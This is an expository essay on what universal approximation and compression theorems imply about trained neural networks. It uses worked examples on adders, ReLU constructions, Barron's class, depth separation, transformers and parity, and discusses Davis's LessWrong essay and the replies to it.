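# Function approximation, data compression and what trained neural networks represent

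## The two claims and the question they raise

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through examples, and the resulting networks translate text, transcribe speech and write stories. Two general claims often appear in explanations of why this works. One is that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. The other is that a good model of some data is also a good compressor of that data. Both claims have a mathematical basis, but they concern a network's inputs and outputs, and it is much less clear what they imply about the computation in between.

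A network takes in a list of numbers and returns another. An image goes in as pixel values, and a sentence goes in as the index numbers of its words. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant (usually counted among the weights too) and applies a simple "activation" rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. With different weights, the same arrangement of units computes a different function. Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) describes a model as a family of equations, and training as a search through the family for the equation that best describes the examples. In one of its illustrations, a curve predicts a child's height from age and gives 139 cm at age ten.

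The search requires a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose the model is simply height = w × age, and w starts at 13. For a ten-year-old who is 139 cm tall, the model predicts 130 cm, which is 9 cm too short, so the squared error is 81. The slope of that error with respect to w is −180, so raising w slightly lowers the error. A step of one thousandth of the slope moves w to 13.18, which raises the prediction to 131.8 cm and reduces the squared error to about 52. Gradient descent repeats this procedure many times, adjusting all the weights at once and using many examples.

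A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers also measure its loss on examples set aside as test data. If the network does well on these too, it generalises.

### Function, weights and representation

Two programs can add single digits in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table of a hundred entries, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The other starts at the first number and counts up as many steps as the second number. On single digits they compute the same function, so testing them on those inputs can't tell the methods apart. Given 12 + 7, however, the counting program returns 19, while the table has no entry.

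People often confuse three things about a neural network: the function it computes, the weights that compute it, and the representation, which is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) separates them in about the simplest network that has a hidden layer. The network has two layers of weights and no activation function. A matrix of input weights W₁ turns the input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and a matrix of readout weights W₂ turns h into the output W₂W₁x. The weights are W₁ and W₂, the representation is h, and the function depends only on the product W₂W₁.

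Such a network, with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, can add in different ways. In a late adder, the hidden units hold a and b unchanged, and the readout sums them. In an early adder, the first hidden unit holds a + b and the second holds b, and the readout copies the first and ignores the second. With inputs 3 and 4, the hidden activity is (3, 4) in the late adder and (7, 4) in the early adder, and both output 7. Unlike the table and the counting program, these two networks agree on every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

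The two adders also differ in how similar their hidden patterns are for different inputs. A common, rough way to measure this similarity is to multiply the hidden patterns for two inputs entry by entry and add up the products. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is 0 in the late adder and 1 in the early adder. A researcher who looked only at hidden activity would conclude that only the early adder treats these inputs as related, although both networks perform the same task.

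The example generalises. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, so the network still computes the same function. The function can also change while the representation stays the same, as when the late adder keeps its hidden layer but its readout subtracts instead of adding. Braun and colleagues analysed linear networks exactly and simulated nonlinear ones, and found that function and representation can each change without the other. Weights are distinct from both, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weight matrices but only relabels the units.

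### Probabilities and bits

Many networks return probabilities rather than a single answer. A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it gives the sequence a probability of 1/64.

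Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures such probabilities in bits. An outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. McAllester's lecture slides *Some Information Theory* (2023) motivate the unit with the example of 256 equally likely values, where picking one out takes 8 bits, or one byte. Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory* uses a pack of cards, where learning a card's suit gives 2 bits and learning the exact card gives about 5.7. The three tokens above carry 1, 2 and 3 bits, and because the logarithm turns products into sums, the sequence carries 6 bits.

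Entropy, H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p, is the average number of bits per outcome when the outcomes follow their true probabilities. A source that emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. No code that lets a receiver recover the letters exactly can use fewer bits on average.

Usually nobody knows the true probabilities, so a model estimates them as q. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over what the source actually emits. A model that assigns equal probability to A, B, C and D uses 2 bits for every letter, so its cross-entropy on this source is 2 bits. The loss used to train language models is the cross-entropy of the training text under the model.

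The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, here 0.25 bits per letter. It is the average number of extra bits needed when a code uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that does happen. Because the entropy depends only on the source, training can lower the cross-entropy loss only by shrinking the KL divergence. Even a perfect model of the four-letter source would have a loss of 1.75 bits per letter.

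### The approximation claim and the compression claim

The approximation claim is that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any margin of error, some sufficiently large network approximates the function to within that margin everywhere in the region. (The theorems differ over which networks qualify.) This means that suitable weights exist, but it leaves open whether training will find them. Hutter notes in *Universality of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides from the AI company DeepMind, that being able to approximate a function is necessary for being able to learn it.

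The compression claim is that anyone with a model that predicts data well can use it to store or send the data in few bits, and that a good compressor can serve as a predictor. Compression here means lossless compression, which lets a receiver rebuild the original exactly. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) treats the method for turning a predictive model into a compressor as standard. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the cross-entropy that training minimises is the expected length of the compressed data, so training a language model amounts to training a compressor.

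### Davis's essay and its replies

People disagree about what the approximation claim implies, and one online argument shows the positions well. In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Davis (2024) set out to describe neural networks the way statistics textbooks do, for readers who had met them mainly in debates about the dangers of AI. In the opening heading, Davis calls deep neural networks "Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators". Davis sees "training" as just a suggestive name for curve-fitting, one that brings to mind a wild animal that might turn on its masters. Adding parameters only lets the curve bend in more places.

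The best example in the essay is a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games. It built on Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action, and records the expected score in each cell. The table doesn't work for a game like Pong, because a situation consists of six continuously varying numbers (two paddle positions, and the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions), and the same six almost never recur. So the researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar values to similar situations. Davis thinks "we swapped a table for a function approximator" is an importantly different story from "we evolved a brain".

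Davis made a similarly deflationary argument about what networks contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had warned that training a system on an exact loss does not create an explicit representation of that loss inside it. Davis agreed, and asked why anyone would want one. A straight line fitted to points by minimising squared error, for example, contains no representation of squared error. Davis did not rule out that a network could contain something like an agent with goals, since functions are a very general class, but thought it more likely that someone would build an agent deliberately, with function approximators as parts.

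In the most relevant reply, a commenter objected that the phrase "function approximators" glosses over the question "how is the function computed?" Some functions are harder to compute than others, and some can't be computed with limited resources. The commenter suggested "approximative function calculators" as a better name, and guessed that a network good at chess would in some sense look ahead in the game, because looking ahead is so useful there. The commenter labelled this as a guess, and the objection doesn't depend on it. Davis's description is true of the table of sums, the counting program, the late adder and the early adder, so it cannot distinguish between them.

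Another commenter under Davis's essay compared two problems to show what approximation leaves out about learning. In the first, sparse parity with noise, the answer depends on whether a few fixed positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones, and the answers given are occasionally wrong. If the positions are 1, 3 and 9, the string 101000001 has ones in all three, so the correct answer is 1. A tiny circuit computes this almost perfectly, yet learning it from random examples appears to take an enormous amount of computation. The second problem is to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists searched for the regularities for decades with little success, but neural networks learned them. The commenter asked what notion of simplicity makes parity complicated and protein folding simple. Someone answered that a small circuit may still be hard to find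 among the vast number of others that fit the same examples. That seems right to me, but it concedes that a small, accurate approximation can exist without training being able to find it.

The dispute over loss functions was partly about terminology. One commenter pointed out that Davis meant only the formula, such as squared error, while Yudkowsky meant the formula together with the training data, which carries information about the process that produced the data. Another commenter made a distinction that matches the one between function and representation. A fitted line behaves optimally with respect to squared error but contains no symbol for it, so it "represents" the loss in a behavioural sense but not in the explicit, internal sense. The same commenter added that even perfect behaviour on the training data would not establish what a network does on different kinds of input.

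The bluntest critic in the comments on Davis's essay said that its use of "just" was an old fallacy. Calling a network just a curve is like calling a tiger just a set of atoms, because a description that fits everything rules nothing out. Davis replied that the essay was for people who had not read the textbooks, and that this critic was never going to get anything out of it. Both can be right, because the textbook picture corrects the idea that a network must be a small animal but doesn't settle what any particular network contains.

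The compression claim has the same gap. The length of the compressed data depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, so two models with identical probabilities compress equally well, however differently they arrive at them. The total length can differ, though, if we also count the bits needed to write down the model. A table of sums for numbers up to 999 needs a million entries, while the counting program stays the same length. If training favoured shorter descriptions, networks that compress well might contain rules instead of tables. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) defends a hypothesis of this kind, that deep learning in effect searches for programs. But neither claim includes such a preference, and the early and late adders show that the function a network computes doesn't determine how it computes it. Can we infer what is inside a trained network from either claim,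 or from both together?

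## What the universal approximation theorems prove

The approximation claim rests on theorems about networks with a single hidden layer. With σ for the activation rule, b for the constant each unit adds (its bias) and c for the output weights, a network with N hidden units computes

f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

For suitable σ, given any continuous g on the region and any error ε > 0, there exist a width N and weights that keep f(x) within ε of g(x) for every x in the region.

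The theorems let the width depend on the function and the allowed error. A more irregular function or a smaller error may need a wider network, and no single width is enough for every function and error. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, compares this with polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function on an interval if their degree is unrestricted, although the polynomials of any one degree are a sparse set.

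Approximating a function is also weaker than computing it exactly. If σ is smooth, every network made from it is smooth too, so no such network can equal |x|, which has a corner at zero, though one can come as close as we like on a bounded region. The region has to be bounded. For example, the ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero, so the graph of a finite one-input ReLU network has finitely many bends. Beyond the last bend the graph is a straight line, and the gap between it and x² grows without limit.

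### The proofs of 1989 and the condition of 1993

An earlier generation of networks, which had no hidden layer, couldn't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Pinkus shows that with any increasing activation, such a network is off by at least 1/2 on at least one of the four possible inputs. By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well on many tasks, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White wondered whether these successes reflected a real capability or were "merely flukes, resulting from selective reporting and a fortuitous choice of problems".

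Several proofs appeared in 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, covered every continuous activation that tends to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. The proof is by contradiction, so it does not show how to construct the network. If networks could not get close to some continuous function, it would be possible to assign positive and negative weights, not all zero, to the points of the region so that the weighted sum of every possible hidden unit's outputs was exactly zero. Cybenko showed that no such assignment exists.

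Funahashi independently proved a similar theorem for bounded, increasing activations, using Fourier analysis. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, showed that networks can also approximate using activations with jumps, "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available". Hornik (1991) removed the requirement that the activation be S-shaped, and required only that it be continuous, bounded and not constant. ReLU is unbounded, but Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, points out that the difference between two shifted ReLU units is a ramp that levels off at both ends, so Funahashi's theorem also applies to ReLU networks.

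Classification needs an extra step because a rule that jumps from "cat" to "not cat" is not continuous. Cybenko proved that a network can approximate such a rule everywhere except on a set of inputs whose volume can be made as small as one likes. The theorem doesn't specify where those inputs lie.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, for continuous activations and many discontinuous ones, a network with one hidden layer is universal if and only if its activation is not a polynomial. It is easy to see why polynomials fail. Suppose σ(t) = t² and there is one input. Each unit computes (wx + b)², which is a quadratic in x, and any sum of quadratics is again a quadratic. Three units are enough to produce any quadratic, so adding more does not expand the set of functions the network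 can represent.

The other half can be shown first for a smooth activation that is not a polynomial, such as the exponential. The expression (e^(hx) − 1)/h uses two units, one of them with input weight zero, and is close to x when h is small. With h = 0.01, it gives 1.005 at x = 1. Similarly, three units can approximate x², four can approximate x³, and so on. Weighted sums of these powers are polynomials, and Weierstrass had proved in the nineteenth century that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval. Leshno and colleagues handled rougher activations by smoothing them first, and several inputs by adding functions that each vary in only one direction. For instance, the product xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². Pinkus later noted that work by Laurent Schwartz in 1944 essentially contained the condition.

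### Building the network by hand

In one dimension we can write the network down. The lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) start from a function g on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than M, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ M|x − y|. They divide the interval into N equal pieces, and on each piece the network outputs the value of g at the left-hand end, which produces a staircase. No point is further than 1/N from the left-hand end of its piece, so the error is at most M/N. Setting N to M/ε, rounded up, keeps the error within ε.

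A threshold unit outputs 0 when x is below a cutoff and 1 otherwise. One unit per stair is enough, with each unit's output weight equal to the rise from the previous stair. For M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the network needs 100 units.

ReLU units can copy the staircase, using two units for each steep ramp, but straight lines are cheaper. Mark the value of g at every cut and join the marks. The unit ReLU(x − b) is flat up to b and rises with slope 1 afterwards, so a single unit at each cut can change the slope of the whole graph by the right amount:

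f(x) = g(0) + s₁ReLU(x) + (s₂ − s₁)ReLU(x − 1/N) + (s₃ − s₂)ReLU(x − 2/N) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the slopes of the successive lines. The error can be largest in the middle of a piece, where g differs from its value at either end by at most M/(2N). The line there is at the average of the two end values, so the error is also at most M/(2N). This time N = M/(2ε), which for M = 1 and ε = 0.01 is 50 units, plus the constant g(0). That is enough even for a function that zigzags at full slope throughout. For a gentle curve like sin x, four units would be enough.

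*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) observes that the staircase version of this network stores the values of g on the grid by storing their increments. The ReLU version works like a printed table of logarithms. For x = 0.51, it interpolates between its entries at 0.50 and 0.52. Whatever g is, the hidden layer's input weights are all 1 and its biases are the positions of the cuts. A 50-unit network for sin x and one for a random zigzag differ only in their readout weights. Their hidden activity is the same for every input, so it doesn't reflect any regularity in g, such as a repeating pattern.

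Leshno and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which a single hidden unit is enough to approximate any continuous function of one variable. The unit has a specially designed activation, whose curve contains the graphs of all polynomials with rational coefficients, placed side by side along the number line and joined so that the curve is continuous. This is possible because there are only countably many such polynomials. To approximate a function on the interval from 0 to 1, one finds a polynomial that is close enough and sets the bias so that inputs in this interval fall on that polynomial's section of the curve. The number of units is therefore a poor measure of how much a network contains unless the activation is simple and the weights have limited precision.

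With several inputs, the same approach divides the region into small boxes instead of intervals. If the range of each input is split into a hundred intervals, two inputs give 10,000 boxes, and each further input multiplies that number by a hundred.

### Transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers mix information between positions in the sequence, and feed-forward layers apply the same weights to each position separately. Because the weights are shared and attention compares tokens only in pairs, it was not obvious that transformers are universal.

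Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, to any desired accuracy, if the sequences have a fixed length and the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region. The input must include a trainable signal for each position, because otherwise shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. The guarantee is a little weaker than the classical theorem's, since it bounds the average error over the region and allows larger errors on small parts of it. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size one and four hidden feed-forward units, and greater accuracy comes from adding layers.

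Their proof has three stages. Feed-forward layers first round every input number to a grid. Attention layers then give each token a code that depends on the entire sequence, so that "I" in "I am happy" gets a different code from "I" in "I am Bob". Finally, more feed-forward layers convert each code into the required output. This is again a lookup table, whose entries are whole sequences. For a grid spacing δ, n tokens and d numbers per token, the number of layers grows like n(1/δ)^(dn). With a spacing of 0.1, three tokens and two numbers per token, that is three million layers, ignoring a constant factor. Yun and colleagues show that no essentially smaller network can work for every continuous function, and they doubt that real transformers, whose depth is fixed, compute such codes exactly.

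The fixed length is a restriction because people use one language model on texts of many lengths. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) extends the result to transformers in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. A single such transformer can approximate a family of functions, one for each length, if and only if the family extends to one continuous function as the sequence samples a signal ever more finely.

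Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass, so it cannot solve some inherently sequential problems on long inputs. It can perform more steps by writing out intermediate tokens and reading them back. This limit is consistent with Yun and colleagues' theorem, which fixes the length of the sequence and then allows as many layers as the function requires.

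Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that a transformer with one attention layer and random weights can approximate functions without any training. They placed a "soft prompt" before the input, which is a list of vectors that can contain any numbers and need not correspond to words. For any function that has a bounded slope, or meets a somewhat weaker condition of the same type, some prompt makes the network approximate it. The weights stay the same for every function, so all the information about the function is in the prompt, which has one vector for each stored example.

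### Other universal families

Hsu and Lai's prompt works by making attention imitate kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s. Kernel regression stores examples and predicts a weighted average of their values, giving nearby examples more weight. Suppose the stored value is 2 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. With a bell-shaped weighting of width 0.5, the weights at x = 0.25 are about 0.88 and 0.32, and the prediction is 2.54. With enough examples and a narrow enough weighting, this method can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, even though it has no hidden layer to train.

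Polynomials are universal by Weierstrass's theorem. So is joining dots with straight lines, which is all the 50-unit network does. Decision trees are universal too. A tree that tests whether x is below 0.5, then whether it is below 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, can reproduce the 100-step staircase exactly with at most seven comparisons per input. Sutherland remarks that people rarely say decision trees can do anything, although it is just as true of them as of neural networks. There is a possible network that closely predicts the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any message of up to 128,000 bytes, and there is an enormous decision tree that does the same.

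Neural networks and polynomials are both universal, so universality can't explain why neural networks translate text well and polynomials don't. The explanation has to come from something else, such as how large the approximations are or which ones training reaches. Universality is mostly useful for ruling families out, because a family without it will fail on some functions however large its members grow, as the networks without a hidden layer did.

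### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not constrain the network outside the region. The 50-unit ReLU network for sin x on the interval from 0 to 1 continues in a straight line past 1, and at x = 3 it outputs about 1.94, while sin 3 is about 0.14. Adding 5·ReLU(x − 1) to the network raises the output at 3 by 10 but changes nothing between 0 and 1, so the new network satisfies the theorem equally well.

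In practice there is a similar freedom between the training examples, because a learner sees only examples and never g. Hutter gives a theorem that implies 80 threshold units can sort the 60,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10 into their ten categories without error (after imperceptible adjustments to the images, if some happen to line up). The theorem holds for any labels, including random ones, so fitting the examples is no evidence that a network has learned anything about cats or ships.

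The theorem also doesn't determine the form of the hidden layer. Four exponential units, with input weights 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, can approximate the polynomial x − x³/6 closely enough to stay within 0.01 of sin x between 0 and 1. Their hidden values all lie between 1 and about 1.03, so the readout needs weights of up to half a million to magnify the tiny differences between them. In the 50-unit ReLU network, the hidden units switch on one after another as x grows. Like the early and late adders, the two networks produce nearly the same outputs from very different hidden activity.

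Halverson points out that the theorems also don't show how to find the weights or how many units a given accuracy requires. Sutherland notes that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit with squared error, so no known method is fast in every case. Cybenko's 1989 paper closes by asking which properties of a function determine the number of units. Cybenko strongly suspected that the great majority of problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

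## How many units a function needs, and why its structure matters

Cybenko's suspicion is easy to confirm for a lookup table, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 100 cells for one input but 10²⁰ for ten. At one byte per cell, the ten-input table would fill a hundred million terabytes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs and a grid of 10⁶¹⁴⁴ cells. The collection's 60,000 photographs would leave practically all of those cells empty.

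### What smoothness buys

A grid is a crude method, and a cleverer one might need far fewer numbers. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, found a limit that applies to grids, polynomials and networks alike. Take all functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose values and derivatives up to order s stay between −1 and 1. Suppose a family with W adjustable numbers comes within ε of every one of them. Then

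W ≥ c ε^(−d/s)

where c does not depend on ε. For ten inputs and an error of 0.01, ε^(−d/s) is 10²⁰ if only first derivatives are bounded, the same as for the grid. It falls to 10¹⁰ with two orders of derivatives and to 100 with ten. Smoothness can therefore make up for dimension, but a function of 3,072 inputs would need about 300 orders of bounded derivatives just to get back down to 10²⁰.

The theorem requires the weights to change continuously as the target changes. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, points out that the best weights often jump instead. Without this requirement, Yarotsky could prove only that a ReLU network needs about ε^(−d/(2s)) weights, which is 10¹⁰ in the first case above. Very deep networks can reach the same accuracy with that many.

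The saving disappears if we count bits instead of weights. We can divide the region into small cells and put a smooth bump in each, pointing either up or down. A bump of width h can be about h^s high before its derivatives get too large, so about ε^(−d/s) bumps slightly taller than ε fit in the region. Any two different patterns differ by more than 2ε at the top of some bump, so no network is within ε of both. A description of the network must therefore contain at least one bit per bump. In the example, that is about 10²⁰ bits, so a network with 10¹⁰ weights would need about 10¹⁰ bits per weight.

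Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, compare many methods in this way and conclude that, in bits, none fundamentally improves on the classical rates. Their most extreme example is a formula with three adjustable numbers that can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1:

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down, which cuts the interval into about θ₃ steps. A suitable, enormous θ₂ then brings the outer cosine close to whatever value is chosen for each step. The formula has only three parameters, but it is no shorter than a lookup table of those values because the digits of θ₂ contain the whole table.

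### Barron's class

Some functions of many inputs are much cheaper than these limits suggest. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, described a large class of them by treating a function as a sum of waves. If f̂(ω) is the amount of the wave with frequency ω, define

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

For a function written as a sum of waves, let C be the total of each wave's amplitude multiplied by its frequency, so that C is large for functions that oscillate a lot. For a single wave cos(a·x), C is the length of the vector a. Barron proved that if C is finite, some network with one hidden layer of n S-shaped units has an average squared error of at most (2rC)²/n on a ball of radius r. The formula does not include the number of inputs, so with r = 1 and C = 1, 40,000 units are enough to bring the typical error down to 0.01, whether there are ten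 inputs or three thousand.

The proof expresses the function as a weighted average over infinitely many possible hidden units and draws n at random. This works like an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the country's population.

Barron also showed that the hidden units have to suit the target. If someone fixes n hidden units in advance and adjusts only the readout, the squared error for the worst functions in the class cannot shrink faster than (1/n)^(2/d). With ten inputs, a typical error of 0.01 again requires on the order of 10²⁰ units. The 50-unit network for sin x had a fixed hidden layer of this kind, the same for every target. So with many inputs, the hidden layer of a small network for one of Barron's functions usually reflects something about the function. The connection is loose, because a second random draw produces different hidden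 units that work about as well.

The bound can also depend on the number of inputs, d, through C. Barron warned that C is often exponentially large in d, but listed many functions for which it grows only like d or √d. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a forum essay on learning theory, mentions only the exponential growth, which makes the result sound weaker than it is.

Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, argues that Barron's functions have a different kind of smoothness, suited to networks with one hidden layer, and that they don't defy the curse when measured by that smoothness. Mao and Xu reach a similar view by counting the bits needed to pick out one function from Barron's class, which are fewer because the class is small. On both accounts, the functions need few units because the class is restricted, and I think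 that is the right way to read Barron's theorem.

Finding a network that meets the bound is a separate problem. Barron showed that one can choose the units one at a time and still meet the bound, but he knew of no method that provably does this in a reasonable time when there are many inputs.

### What depth saves

Barron's networks have one hidden layer. For some functions, further layers save an enormous number of units, and the standard example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts with a tent-shaped function on the interval from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLU units:

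T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

The tent function T(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into another copy gives T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) forms a complete tent. It forms another as x goes from ½ to 1. The result has two teeth, and each further copy doubles the number.

After 20 copies, the graph has 524,288 teeth and 1,048,575 bends between 0 and 1. The deep network computes this function with 40 ReLU units. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575, because each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the graph. The deep network needs fewer units because it composes functions, which can multiply the number of straight pieces, while adding functions can at most add up their pieces.

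Accepting a rough approximation doesn't help much either. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at 2²⁰ points. By Telgarsky's argument, the output of a one-layer network with 100,000 units is on the wrong side of ½ for at least a fifth of them. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a later, more general version of the theorem also covers boosted decision trees, and compares it with older results showing that limiting a logic circuit's depth can make the circuit exponentially larger.

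The deep network is small because the sawtooth repeats itself. All 20 stages can use the same weights, so the function is just "apply the tent 20 times". A zigzag with a million bends at random heights has no such short description, and by the bit count above, networks of 40 ordinary-precision units can approximate only a tiny fraction of such zigzags.

Zhao cautions that the theorem concerns particular functions, and doesn't prove that practical tasks resemble them or that training would find the compact network. The sawtooth is also so steep that moving x by about a millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth disappears if we measure a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its units. For example, if the tent is only half as high, its output never exceeds ½, so the next copy uses only its rising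 side and no new teeth appear. Citing work by Hanin and Rolnick, *Approximation is expensive* adds that ReLU networks typically learn functions with far fewer straight pieces than they could express.

The sawtooth does have a practical use, though. Yarotsky used it to compute squares:

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

At x = ¼ this gives ¼ − ⅛ − 1/16 = 1/16, and all later terms are zero. Ten sawtooth terms keep the error below 0.0000003 everywhere between 0 and 1. Computing them takes 20 ReLU units if connections can skip layers, while a network with one hidden layer needs more than 700 for the same accuracy. The steepest sawteeth get the smallest weights, so the result is a gentle curve. A network that can square can also multiply, because xy is a combination of squares, and with addition and multiplication it can carry out many calculations.

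### Functions made of small steps

Many functions with a large number of inputs can be broken down into steps that each take only a few inputs. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calls such functions compositionally sparse. Their steps form a graph without loops, and each step has at most k inputs, where k stays small however many inputs the whole function has.

Suppose a function of ten inputs combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and so on, for nine steps with two inputs each. At a spacing of 0.01, a table for one step has 10,000 cells, so nine tables have 90,000, compared with 10²⁰ for a single table. The real figure for the nine tables is somewhat higher because errors build up from step to step. Mhaskar and Poggio proved that a deep network whose connections follow the function's steps needs on the order of ε^(−k/s) units per step, instead of ε^(−d/s) for the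 whole function, where ε is the error, s is the smoothness, k is the number of inputs per step and d is the total number of inputs.

Poggio argues that this covers every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time. Each step of a program changes only a few bits, depending on a few others, so one can write the run as a circuit of small steps. If the running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, so does the size of the circuit.

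But a condition that covers every function computable in practice can't be used to predict which ones networks learn easily. It covers both encryption and sparse parity, the hard-to-learn problem from the debate about Davis's essay. Poggio answers that each small step is learnable if the data include its inputs and outputs. For parity, the examples would also have to include the running answer after each relevant position, and the problem is hard because they include only the final answer.

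### Compiling an algorithm into a network

If we know an algorithm for the target function, we can build the network directly. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) proved a general theorem for this construction in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*. They start from a circuit of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications, maxima and roots. They replace each operation with a small block of units that imitates it, and connect the blocks as the operations were connected. If the circuit is within ε of the target, the network is within 2ε.

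The size of the network depends on which operations the circuit uses. For circuits of additions and multiplications, the number of nonzero weights grows at most in proportion to the circuit's depth times the sum of its width and its number of wires. For circuits with maxima or roots, the general bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth, which Kratsios and colleagues describe as a worst case. The theorem therefore guarantees a network of comparable size to the circuit when the circuit is shallow, but its guarantee is much weaker when the circuit is deep.

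Kratsios and colleagues motivate the approach with two curves, √x and a Brownian path, which is the jagged track of a randomly jostled particle. Both have the same degree of smoothness, so the classical estimate is about ε⁻² units for each. They lower the estimate for √x to about ε⁻¹, because √x, unlike a typical Brownian path, has a simple recipe.

Finding shortest routes shows how large the saving can be. Given the direct distances between ten towns, the task is to find the shortest route between every pair. There are 45 inputs, so a grid with a spacing of 0.01 would have 10⁹⁰ cells. The standard algorithm takes each town in turn and checks, for every pair of other towns, whether going through it is shorter than the best route so far. This requires only additions and minima, and a ReLU unit gives the minimum exactly:

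min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

Each of the ten rounds needs 36 units for the comparisons and 45 to pass on the current distances, so a network of 810 ReLU units solves the problem exactly. With other activations, the blocks only approximate the minimum, but Kratsios and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of towns, the network grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε).

*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) had already shown that a ReLU network can reproduce essentially any circuit exactly in a computer's finite-precision arithmetic, with wiring that mirrors the circuit's. Both papers concern networks that somebody constructs from a known algorithm. The 2026 paper's bounds don't cover training time or the precision of the weights, and it concludes that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator" between architectures.

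### From the target to the trained network

Suppose a network of modest size approximates a target function of many inputs well over the whole region. The bit count then implies that the target is unusual, because short descriptions can cover only a tiny fraction of the smooth functions of that many inputs. The target must have some regularity that makes a short description possible. If we also know an efficient algorithm for computing the target, we can usually build a compact network that follows the algorithm step by step. It doesn't follow that a trained network which performs well must contain those steps too.

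Parity shows why this doesn't follow. The task is to decide whether a string of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One network goes through the string and uses two ReLU units at each position to update a running answer. Another has a single hidden layer of 100 threshold units. The first unit switches on if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on. The readout alternately adds and subtracts their outputs, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

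Both networks are small and correct for every string, but only the first contains the running answers. In the second, a string with a single 1 at position 10 produces the same hidden activity as a string with a single 1 at position 90, so nobody could tell from that activity whether the first fifty positions contain an odd number of ones. The second network still uses a regularity in the task, since only the total number of ones matters, but a researcher would not find the step-by-step algorithm in it.

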